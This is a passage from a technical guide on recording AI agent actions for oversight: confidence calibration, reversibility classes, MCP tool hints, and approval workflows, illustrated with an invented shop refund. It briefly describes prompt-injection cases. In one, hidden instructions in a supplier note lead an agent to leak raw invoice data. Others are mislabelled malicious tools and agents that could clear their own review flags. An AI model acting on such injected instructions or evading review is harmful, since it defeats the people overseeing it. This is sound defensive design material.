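| 600 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.066 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
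| 1,000 | | | | **0.101** |

Stated confidence differs from actual accuracy by about ten percentage points on average. In the top band, a confidence of 0.96 implies 24 wrong actions among 600, but there were 90, nearly four times as many.

The gap in the bottom band may be due to chance, since 100 actions with a true rate of 55% could easily produce a result of 50%. Bands with few actions also push the ECE up, because random gaps in either direction count as errors, and the ECE changes with the number of bands. The shop should therefore fix its bands in advance and publish the number of actions in each one.

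### One check per action type, and another after each change

The 600 actions in the top band might consist of 400 emails, 95% of them correct, and 200 refunds, 65% of them correct, with a mean confidence of 0.96 in both groups. The emails are almost perfectly calibrated. The refunds are not, because a confidence of 0.96 implies eight errors and there are 70. A manager who looked only at the combined accuracy of 85% would worry too much about the emails and far too little about the refunds.

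Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the agent states a confidence of 0.70 for equal numbers of order notes and refunds, and 80% of the notes but 60% of the refunds are correct, the combined band shows no gap between confidence and accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of tool affects confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, working without tools and after training to use them. With web search, its average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 0.859 to 0.967 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. With a tool for running code, it fell from 0.971 to 0.890 on a set of mathematics problems. Xuan and colleagues attribute the rise to noisy search results and the fall to the definite feedback from running code. The subject matter also differed, so the tools may not be the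 whole cause, and a 3-billion-parameter model is a weak guide to current systems. But either explanation is a reason to check confidence separately for refunds and emails.

A new model needs a new calibration check even if it is more accurate than the old one. Lin and colleagues put the same 300 HotpotQA questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and to an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B. Gemini answered 71.7% correctly and Qwen 65.7%, but Gemini's calibration error, measured at each step against the final answer, was higher, at 0.248 compared with 0.125. A team that switched from Qwen to Gemini and kept its old correction would have gained accuracy, but its confidence scores would have become a worse guide to errors. Changes to the prompt or the tools can have the same effect, so calibration should be measured afresh whenever one of the version fields changes.

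### A calibrated score can still be useless

Of the 1,000 actions, 770 were correct. If the shop replaced every stated confidence value with 0.77, its ECE would be zero, but E-12 would have no way to tell a doubtful refund from a safe one.

Separation can be measured with AUROC, which Advani used to score models that judged agents' work. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct action has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If all actions in a band count as tied, the shop's original values score 0.65. If the shop corrected them by replacing 0.96 with 0.85, 0.80 with 0.70 and 0.55 with 0.50, the ECE on these actions would fall to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.65 because the order of the values would not change.

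Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested several confidence scores on small open coding models. One model, working at a command line, succeeded in 22.5% of tasks. Its calibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.482. A score built from changes in the model's internal state had a worse ECE, 0.093, but a better AUROC, 0.727. Anyone choosing between the two by calibration error alone would have picked the token probabilities, which did not distinguish successes from failures.

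### How well agents predict their own success

The study by Kaddour and colleagues is the most direct test. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial software changes. A second agent running the same model estimated the probability of success before the work began, during it, or after seeing the finished patch, depending on the condition. This agent could read the code but could not run the tests.

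| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate after the work | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, bug-hunting review | AUROC before / after / bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates separated good patches from bad ones only a little better than chance. For every model, estimates made beforehand separated them slightly better than estimates made after seeing the finished patch, although with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success in advance because it doubted that anyone could find the right setting name without outside reference. The reviewing agent estimated 82% after reading a plausible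 patch, but the patch failed.

Instructions to look for bugs lowered the calibration error (ECE) for all three models, but for GPT-5.2-Codex the lower estimates contained no new information, because they fell by about the same amount on good and bad patches. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates did much better, with an ECE of 0.01. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on bad patches, as they should in a useful review, though again the sample is too small to be sure.

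Lin and colleagues' August 2026 test of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that the problem persisted in later models. Gemini was overconfident at every step, by about 25 percentage points early in a run. Its stated confidence was still better than the step number alone at ranking successful runs above failed ones. In the household simulation, the step number was the better predictor, and Llama-3.1-8B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, meaning that the runs it was more confident about were more likely to fail.

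These results complicate the common advice to use stated confidence to rank cases, but not as a probability until someone has corrected it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also finds stated confidence consistently above the observed success rate, gives this advice. The caution about probabilities is sound, but whether stated confidence ranks cases well depends on the model and the task, so an organization has to test it on its own agents' actions.

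Confidence scores trained on past outcomes do better than stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues reduced the token probabilities of each run to 48 features, such as how confidence changed between steps, and fitted a simple statistical model to runs with known results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ECE fell from 0.454 for stated confidence to 0.102, and the AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Another model graded the answers and agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time, so the labels contain some errors.

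Mammen and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal state at the moments when it chose an action. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across three models and three kinds of coding task. Only companies that run the model themselves can use this method.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from code, exam questions and simulations, where a program or an answer key can check the result. None of the studies measured an agent's confidence that a customer was owed a refund.

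### Log the number or leave it out?

The case for leaving out an uncalibrated value is that people will believe it. A figure such as 0.95 looks like a measurement, and E-12 can't tell from the approval screen that the true rate might be 0.65. Lin and colleagues warn that users may take such estimates as guarantees, and that the way a system presents them can affect decisions. An employee with twelve refunds waiting won't see a note in the documentation that the field is experimental. Even if the screen hides the value, someone who later builds a dashboard will find a column called "confidence" and average it.

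An agent's confidence estimates can be calibrated later only if they are logged when it acts. Asking the agent again months afterwards gives a different estimate, possibly from a different model. Calibration needs only a modest number of known outcomes. In Lin and colleagues' question-answering runs, a correction fitted to 25 labelled runs usually improved on the raw confidence figures, and one fitted to 200 almost always did, though neither made the figures better at separating success from failure. They also note that more error is acceptable in a score that only annotates a log than in one that decides whether an irreversible action goes ahead.

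Logging confidence is the better choice if the shop will collect outcomes to check it against. The main risk is that people or systems will use the value before it has been checked. The shop can store it under a name such as "raw_confidence_uncalibrated", keep it off the approval screen and out of the policy engine, and check it against a random sample of outcomes for each action type. If it passes on both calibration and separation, the shop should store the corrected value in a second field with the version of the correction, and leave the raw value unchanged. The field should stay at "not_assessed" for claims that nobody plans to check, such as whether an apology satisfied the customer.

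## Recording whether an action can be undone

If the lamp refund turns out to be a mistake, the shop will want its 60 euros back. Employee E-12 can use a confidence value to judge how likely a mistake is, but not what the shop could do about it. The record therefore also needs a reversibility class, a label showing whether and how the shop can undo the action, and who can do it.

Reversibility is easy to confuse with permission, severity and confidence. An agent may have permission to email any customer, but nobody can take back an email that the customer has read. An email with a misspelt name is permanent but trivial. If an agent overwrites every order note, the notes can be restored from a copy, but staff might spend a morning unable to answer complaints. An agent may also be 99% sure that a payment is correct when no one can reverse it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats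 reversibility as an addition to the other checks, not a substitute for them, because even a reversible action may do serious harm before it is undone.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi define five classes:

| Class | Name | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent, within a stated boundary |
| R1 | Restorable | The actor can restore the earlier state exactly |
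| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the actor accepts, at a limited and knowable cost |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things also belong here |
| R4 | Irreversible | The action disclosed something, destroyed something beyond recovery, or had another effect that nobody can recall or compensate |

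An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the earlier state in full.
2. The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log that stores the old text of an order note meets the first condition but may meet neither of the others.

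The class describes the effect of a call that works as requested, so it does not cover a payment provider that pays out 600 euros instead of 60. An action with several effects gets the highest class that applies to any of them. A call that matches no rule gets R4. Under the suggested policy, an agent carries out R0 and R1 actions on its own.

### The note, the refund and the email

Looking up order 4817 is R0. Editing the order note is R1 if the order system keeps the old text, the agent can write it back, and only employees see the notes. If customers can read the notes on their account page, the third condition fails as soon as C-338 opens the page. If the system overwrites the old text without keeping a copy, the edit is R4, even if the old text was unimportant.

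The refund is harder to classify. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund or delete command does not show that an action's consequences are limited. The same is true of a command to cancel a refund. Suppose the shop's payment provider cancels accepted refunds for a fixed fee until it sends the money at 18:00. The refund is R2 until then. After 18:00 it is R3, because an employee has to ask C-338 to return the money.

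The email is R4, because Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction would fix a wrong delivery date, but it would not help if the email contained another customer's address. The shop could reasonably adopt either rule, as long as it applies the same one to every email. If it chooses R4, it should not also adopt the suggested policy for that class, which would require a person to authorise every routine email.

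Side effects can also make an action hard to classify. Suppose the order system automatically notifies customers when somebody edits their order. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notices and classify the edit by whether the actor can restore the order. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notice would choose a higher class, and that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

### How the class changes

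The class depends on a call's arguments as well as the tool. A file-editing tool may have a preview mode that shows the change without making it, so the same tool is R0 with one argument and R1 or higher without it. In the shop, an email tool with the argument "save as draft" would leave a message that only employees can see. Waghmare and Sufi start from the class of the tool's broadest effect and lower it only when the arguments match a narrow form that somebody has defined as safe. The absence of a dangerous word is not enough to lower it, because a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads but can call a function that writes. An AI assistant made a similar error in their own review when it proposed R0 for a browser search tool and missed an option that saves the results to a file.

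An action's class can change over time even if no one touches the record. The refund moves from R2 to R3 at 18:00, and the note stops being R1 when the order system deletes its old versions. A log should keep the class that applied when the agent acted and the time that class expires. If a program overwrote the class at 18:00, an investigator would wrongly conclude that the agent had made a refund it could not cancel.

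Other people's later edits are the least obvious cause of change. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Put back the whole saved file | Put it back only if nothing has changed | Merge, removing only the agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | restored | restored | restored |
| Somebody edited another paragraph | erased that person's work | left the file alone | removed the agent's edit, kept the other |
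| Somebody edited the same line | erased that person's work | left the file alone | left the file alone |

All four versions of the test file gave the same results. When the harness could not save a copy before an edit, the class fell back to R4 and the harness withheld the edit.

They found similar problems in Git, a program that developers use to keep successive versions of their files. The documented way to undo a commit, or saved version, is to go back one commit. That worked for an ordinary commit, but if a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Undoing a commit made in the middle of a merge restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. The registry had listed Git commits as R1 without mentioning either case.

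In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Undoing this by deleting the table also erased the row, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A test that compared only the first and last states would have counted this as a perfect recovery. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a check should establish both that the mistaken change is gone and that later legitimate work has survived. For changed values, their safest procedure restored the old value only if the current one was still the agent's, and altered nothing if somebody had since changed the same row.

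The shop can use that procedure for the order note. If the note still reads "Lamp broken in transit, refunded", the shop would restore the old text. Otherwise, an employee would decide what to do.

Whether an action can be undone can even depend on the software in use, so no single reversibility class for "close tab" would be right in every case. In the same study, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. It did not recover text from an unsaved rich-text editor in any of the three browsers. When the page saved every keystroke locally, the text was recovered in all three.

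The recovery tests used small invented files and databases on local machines. The later edits came one at a time, so the tests did not cover two people writing at the same moment. The tests show specific ways an undo can fail, but not how often undo fails in real use.

### Hints supplied with a tool

A shop that connects its agent to dozens of tools may hope that the tools come with this information. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which a "server" offers tools and a "client" in the harness calls them. Since March 2025, the author of a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post on the project's blog, describes them and gives the value that applies when the author leaves one out:

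| Hint | Meaning if true | If missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool does not change its environment | false | skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | the tool may destroy data, not only add to it | true | warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false | retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | the tool deals with outside parties or systems | true | check the output for untrusted content |

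The default for each missing hint is the worst case, so a client should assume that a tool with no hints may destroy data and reach outsiders. The shop's harness could use the idempotent hint to decide whether to retry a refund call that the payment provider has not answered.

The Model Context Protocol's "destructive" hint does not show whether an action can be undone. The protocol's reference documentation sets the hint to false for tools that only add things. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a tool's author could honestly mark an email tool as non-destructive, even though a sent email usually can't be recalled. The same applies to a tool that issues refunds.

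The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The designers compromised by calling every property a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the project's post, most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust, which gives little protection to someone who installs a server they found online.

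The shop could accept hints from a server its own staff maintain. For any other server, it should keep the tools at R4 until an employee has checked them. Hints don't enforce anything, so where the shop needs a guarantee, for instance that a tool cannot send customer data out, the post recommends network controls or an isolated environment.

Six separate proposals would change these hints, according to the charter of the Model Context Protocol group that works on them. Meanwhile, a company that runs both the server and the harness could store a reversibility class in a tool's private metadata field, but other companies' clients would ignore it.

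### Hints compared with a registry

Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which lists each tool's class and the reason for it. The registry puts 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 115 (21.5%) in R4, and only 88 in the three classes between.

To compare the registry with the hints, they converted each tool's hints into a class. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that deal with outsiders became R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the others became R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because none of the hints concerns compensation.

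Of the 481 tools that could be compared, 118 (24.5%) had different classes under the hints and the registry. The hints gave the higher class for 85 tools and the lower one for 33. For 61 tools, using the hints instead of the registry would change whether the suggested policy requires the agent to ask a person. The hints were stricter for 41 of these and laxer for 20. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint, but the registry places them in R4.

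The registry's labels are drafts that its makers wrote with the help of AI, so the hints were not necessarily wrong in all 118 cases. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rating 148 and leaving two open for lack of evidence. For 139 of the 148, an AI proposed the ratings and he approved them in batches. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67 and lower for six. Waghmare and Sufi say the comparison is neither an accuracy estimate nor independent agreement.

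Most disagreements were in the middle classes. The review confirmed 28 of the 34 sampled tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but only 17 of the 80 rated tools in R1, R2 and R3, including just one of the 31 in R1. A wrong label matters most in R1, because that label permits an agent to change things without asking. The disagreements came largely from assumptions, such as who performs the recovery and whether outsiders have seen the change. A log entry that contains only "R1" omits those assumptions, so it should also include the reason for the label.

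### Would the classes catch harmful actions?

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 2,158 recorded runs. About half came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes runs in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent, and the rest from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark. For each recorded call, they worked out whether a given policy would have paused it for approval. They compared three policies:

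| Policy | Harmful actions paused, of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Labels on individual tools can miss this risk. As the MCP project also points out, a tool for searching emails is riskier in a session that includes a tool for contacting outsiders.

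The guard paused 11 more harmful actions than the write rule and added only nine pauses in the harmless runs. But all 11 depend on treating a web page fetch as a possible leak, since an agent can put private data into the address it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web pages as ordinary reading, the guard paused 18 harmful actions, the same number as the write rule.

The 29 cases also leave out 18 of the 47 runs in which attacks succeeded, because the researchers could not tie those successes to a particular action. All the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody reran an agent to see what it would have done after a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi had expected the classes to reduce needless approval requests, but the replay did not support that. Saving a copy of each file first, so that some edits would count as R1, removed one pause from the harmless runs and 14 from the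 runs with hidden instructions.

### Searching for an undo before acting

A registry holds somebody's judgement about each tool in advance. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a program look for a way back before every call that changes something. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it, which one only compensates for it and what is lost, or that nothing does. The program then assembles a candidate sequence of undo steps and gives each step a score φ:

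- for an exact inverse, φ = w, where w is the author's confidence in the entry, up to 1
- for an inverse that works only under some condition, φ = w if the condition holds at that moment, and 0 otherwise
- for compensation, φ = w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a number between 0 and 1
- for an irreversible step or an effect on the outside world, φ = 0.

The sequence gets the lowest score among its steps. In the main experiment, the program blocked any call that scored below 0.80 or had no undo sequence. If the shop's author gave "cancel refund" a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 for the fee, the refund would score 0.855 and go ahead. With a loss of 0.20, it would score 0.76 and the program would block it.

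Kang and colleagues tested six models in the airline, retail and telecom tasks of tau2-bench. Task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The clearest gains, of 0.11 to 0.18 points, were for four weaker models in the airline tasks. Most models did worse in retail, where the score of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The program had blocked returns and exchanges because it classed them as effects on the outside world, although they can be exactly what a customer wants and a refund agent could hardly do its job without them.

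It is also unclear whether the search helped. In one variant for the airline tasks, the program accepted only exact inverses. The airline list contained none, so the program blocked nearly every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Kang and colleagues accept that they have not shown a benefit beyond cautious refusal. They never executed the undo sequences, and a task score does not measure harm prevented. The useful part for a log is the search's output, which names an undo path and the step that makes it fail.

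Zhai and colleagues study a different problem, in which a user changes the request while the agent is working. They classify actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. The scheme follows the "saga" pattern from database research, in which each step of a long transaction has a compensating step. They mainly conclude that no amount of planning skill removes the loss caused by an irreversible step already taken. If C-338 writes at 10:09:45 to ask for a new lamp instead, the harness can search the log for the earliest action that conflicts with the new request. That action is the refund, so the harness can keep the earlier lookup. In tests with simulated tools, this method matched the quality of starting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

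"Idempotent" is a poor label for actions in a log. Zhai and colleagues use it for actions that change nothing, but their formula only requires that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an order as "refunded" meets that requirement, even though it changes the order. In MCP, the word has the same meaning as in the formula.

The three schemes would classify the shop's actions roughly as follows:

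| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | R0 | idempotent | not scored |
| Edit the note, old text saved | R1 | reversible | exact inverse |
| Refund, before 18:00 | R2 | compensable | compensation |
| Refund, after the money has gone | R3 | irreversible | score 0 |
| Email to the customer | R4 | compensable | score 0 |

### How often agents do something irreversible

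Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available figure for how often agents take irreversible actions in real use. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, 0.8% (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, labeled each call using its surrounding context but not the full session, and could not tell whether a call was part of a test.

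Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of 355,942 tool calls (0.3%) in the SWE-chat coding sessions matched a pattern for irreversible commands. The pattern covers recursive deletions, hard resets and forced pushes, which overwrite a shared copy of the code. It would count the deletion of a temporary folder that a program can rebuild, and would miss an irreversible call that used none of these commands.

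The two figures rest on different definitions, so the gap between them means little. Software work also made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample and all of SWE-chat. Programmers' agents read and edit files repeatedly, which keeps the share of irreversible calls low. The agent that handled order 4817 made only four calls, and one of them, the email, counts as irreversible under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, so its share is 25%.

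Zhai and colleagues propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. For the shop's four tools, it would be 2/4 once refunds have settled. The ratio is easy to compute before the agent starts, but it gives a tool used a hundred times a day the same weight as one used once a year. A shop with an action log can count calls instead of tools.

### Fields to record

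Seven fields cover what a reader needs. The values below are invented, and they assume that the order system keeps old notes for 90 days:

| Field | Refund (a2) | Order note (a3) | Email (a4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class when the agent acted | R2 | R1 | R4 |
| Reason | provider cancels for a fixed fee | old text saved; only staff see notes | content sent to a customer |
| Undo method | cancel R-9034 | write back the old text if the note is unchanged | none; a correction is possible |
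| Who can undo it | refund agent, E-12 | refund agent, E-12 | nobody |
| Time limit | 2 March, 18:00 | 31 May | not applicable |
| Saved state | not applicable | note 4817, version 3 | not applicable |
| Result of undo | not attempted | deferred | not attempted |

The harness should assign the class from written rules and store the version of those rules, as it does for the refund limit. If the agent chose the class, it could label its own actions R1 and avoid review. When an employee overrides the rules, the record should include their reason. Waghmare and Sufi do not allow overrides that lower the class of a disclosure.

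The saved state needs the most care. Waghmare and Sufi require the harness to confirm that the copy exists before the action runs, and to log a reference to it. The copy can justify R1 only for what it contains, so a saved order note can justify R1 for the note, but not for a refund the agent made in the same session.

An attempt to undo an action is itself an action and gets its own record, linked to the original. Suppose that on 4 March the shop learns that the lamp left the warehouse already broken. E-12 asks the agent to restore the old note, but a colleague has added a line since:

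```json
{
  "action_id": "a58", "undo_of": "a3", "requested_by": "E-12",
  "time": "2026-03-04T09:20:05+01:00",
  "outcome": {
    "status": "deferred", "reason_code": "CHANGED_SINCE",
    "agent_change_removed": false, "later_work_preserved": true
  }
}
```

The last two fields are separate because an undo can succeed at one and fail at the other, as it did with the SQLite table. Over time, the shop can also use these records to check its labels. If half of the attempts to restore a note end in "deferred", the shop should stop treating the edit as R1.

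## Recording review flags, approvals and overrides

The lamp refund waited seven minutes for employee E-12, and the log has to show what happened in that time. A yes/no field called "reviewed" can't record enough. Suppose four refunds all have "no" in that field. The first was for 20 euros and needed no review. The second is still waiting for an employee. The third needed approval, but the request expired before anyone answered. A manager paid the fourth through an emergency route that skips approval. An auditor would want to ask about the last two but couldn't tell them from the others using this field. A "yes" is little clearer, since E-12 may have approved the refund, rejected it or changed the amount.

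### The states of a review

The review field needs a fixed list of states, and each change of state needs its own record:

| State | Meaning | Possible next states | What causes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| not_yet_decided | no rule has run on the call | not_required, required, pending | policy engine |
| not_required | the rules ran and none asked for review | required | agent, checker or person |
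| required | the call needs review, but no request has gone out | pending, skipped | harness, or a person allowed to skip review |
| pending | a reviewer has the request | approved, modified, rejected, timed_out, withdrawn, skipped | reviewer, timer, harness, or a person allowed to skip review |
| approved | a reviewer accepted this exact call | required, if the call changes | harness |
| modified | a reviewer accepted the call with different values | required, if the call changes again | harness |
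| rejected | a reviewer refused the call | none | |
| timed_out | nobody answered in time | pending, with another reviewer | harness |
| withdrawn | the request ended before anyone decided | none | |
| skipped | an authorised person let the call run unreviewed | none | |

For the lamp, the harness held the call and sent the request in one step, so the log goes straight from "not_yet_decided" to "pending". If a refund stays at "required" for an hour, the request probably never reached anyone.

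Without a "withdrawn" status, the log can contain refusals that nobody made. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that restarts while a request is open. The process shutting down answers the request with "cancel", and the agent treats this as a person's refusal. When someone stops a session, the harness should withdraw every open request, reject any later answer and tell the model that nobody refused.

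A rule, the agent, a separate checker or a person can set a flag. In the shop, the 50-euro rule flags the lamp refund. The agent might ask for review because a complaint is ambiguous, and a checker might flag a refund that doesn't match the item in the complaint. The service manager might flag every refund on one type of lamp for a week. All four should be able to set a flag, but only a written rule or an authorised person should be able to clear one, because an agent that could clear its own flags could approve its own refunds.

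The log should name the source of each flag, and record every source when several apply. This shows whether the checker only flags refunds that the rule has already caught, in which case the shop is paying for it without benefit. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), another individual internet draft, similarly distinguishes between a trigger that the agent detected, a user's request and a system event.

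### What an approval record contains

The earlier record of E-12's approval held little more than a name, a time and the word "approved". A fuller version looks like this, with invented details:

```json
{
  "review_id": "rv-310", "action_id": "a2", "record_id": "a2-3",
  "flag": {"set_by": "rule", "rule": "refund-limit", "rule_version": "7"},
  "reviewer": {"id": "E-12", "role": "refund_reviewer"},
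  "approved_call": {
    "tool": "issue_refund", "target": "order-4817",
    "arguments": {"amount": 60.00, "currency": "EUR"},
    "fingerprint": "sha256:7be1..."
  },
  "shown": {
    "screen_version": "approval-9",
    "items": ["order-4817", "complaint-4817", "refund-history-4817"],
    "opened": ["complaint-4817"]
  },
  "requested_at": "2026-03-02T10:02:19.165+01:00",
  "opened_at": "2026-03-02T10:08:52+01:00",
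  "decided_at": "2026-03-02T10:09:40+01:00",
  "decision": "approved", "changes": null,
  "reason_code": "DAMAGED_ITEM",
  "valid_until": "2026-03-02T11:09:40+01:00",
  "if_no_answer": "ask_E-05_then_do_not_pay"
}
```

The role shows that E-12 was allowed to approve refunds that day, which an auditor couldn't infer from the staff list a year later. The three times show that the request waited more than six minutes before E-12 opened it, and that E-12 then had it open for 48 seconds.

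The fingerprint ties the approval to one exact call. The harness computes it from the tool, target and arguments when it displays the request, and again just before it sends the refund. If the agent has changed 60 euros to 600, the fingerprints differ and the review goes back to "required". Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) build the same check into their approval system in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

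A fingerprint of the arguments can still miss a change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the agent rewrote the script after the approval, the command and its fingerprint would stay the same. The fingerprint must therefore cover the contents of any file that the call runs or sends, such as an attachment to a customer's email.

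The approval should also work only once and expire. Otherwise the agent could use it to refund the lamp twice, or a delayed call could go through after a colleague has already refunded the customer by phone. The harness should match each answer to its request by identifier, because when several requests are open, an answer could otherwise be applied to one the reviewer never saw.

### When nobody answers

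Someone has to decide in advance what happens to a request that nobody answers. Refusing is the safest default for payments. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, when its coding agent, Claude Code, is run from a script, calls that need approval are denied unless a rule or a program has already approved them. In the shop, the request could pass to the service manager, E-05, after an hour and lapse at the end of the day. The customer would then get a message that a person will reply, because a silent refusal would leave them with a broken lamp and no money.

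The log should distinguish an unanswered approval request from a rejection. An agent that reads "rejected" may conclude that the customer is not entitled to a refund. In Sharif's format, "timeout" means the action itself exceeded its time budget, so using the same value for an unanswered request would make an absent reviewer indistinguishable from a slow payment provider. Sato's draft requires a high-severity alert when a request is approved automatically, and another when the list of designated reviewers runs out.

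### Changes and overrides

Reviewers also change what the agent proposed. If E-12 finds that the lamp cost 50 euros, the record needs both the refund the agent proposed and the corrected one, because the final amount alone wouldn't show the agent's mistake. Sharif's override object has fields for the original action, the reason and an operator identifier, preferably a pseudonym or a role. The harness also has to compute a new fingerprint for the 50-euro refund.

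The log should record overrides of the policy engine separately from corrections to the agent, because repeated overrides of a rule might mean that it is badly written, while repeated corrections point to a fault in the agent. If the engine blocks a refund and E-05 pays it anyway, the record should name the rule that E-05 overrode.

A rejection also needs a scope. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend distinguishing the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. E-12 might reject the lamp refund because the amount is wrong, and then the agent should try again. But if E-12 rejects the refund because they think the customer should get a replacement, a bare "rejected" could lead the agent to offer two refunds of 30 euros instead.

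### How the reviewer reached the decision

A TechTarget article distinguishes an audit trail from a "decision trail", which also shows the evidence that was available, what the AI selected or summarised, what the reviewer saw, and what the reviewer accepted, changed or passed on. In the lamp example, an audit trail could prove that E-12 approved 60 euros under version 7 of the rule, but it might not show whether E-12 had read the customer's complaint or only the agent's summary of it.

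Hossain and colleagues give an example in which this difference decides the outcome. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv and ask for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable. If the reviewer approves, the log records the approval correctly, but the raw data still leaves the company. An investigator can tell whether the reviewer was careless or uninformed only if the log also records what the reviewer saw on the screen.

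The shop can store the version of the approval screen and a reference to each item on it, as in the "shown" field above. Sharif's format has an optional fingerprint of the context given to the reviewer, but it is useless unless the shop also saves the context. Sato keeps written reasons in a separate store and counts the decisions that lack a required reason, so an auditor can see how many reasons are missing without reading every case.

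The agent's text should not frame the reviewer's decision. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a dangerous command may come with a calm explanation written by the model, and requires the harness to show its own reason before the agent's words. E-12 should first see "60.00 is above the 50.00 limit" and then the agent's account of the broken lamp.

### When a review is worth its cost

The 50-euro limit is easy to apply but takes no account of how likely a mistake is or whether the shop could reverse it. A rule based on expected loss does. Review an action when

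p × L × r > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, r is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and c is the cost of one review. Suppose a review costs 2 euros. A mistaken refund costs 60 euros if the shop can't undo it and 5 euros if it can.

| Refund | Chance of error | Loss | Share caught | Benefit of review | Review for 2.00? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot be undone | 5% | 60.00 | 100% | 3.00 | yes |
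| can be undone | 5% | 5.00 | 100% | 0.25 | no |
| cannot be undone | 5% | 60.00 | 60% | 1.80 | no |
| can be undone | 5% | 5.00 | 60% | 0.15 | no |

At a 5% error rate, checking even the refunds that can't be undone is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than two thirds of the errors.

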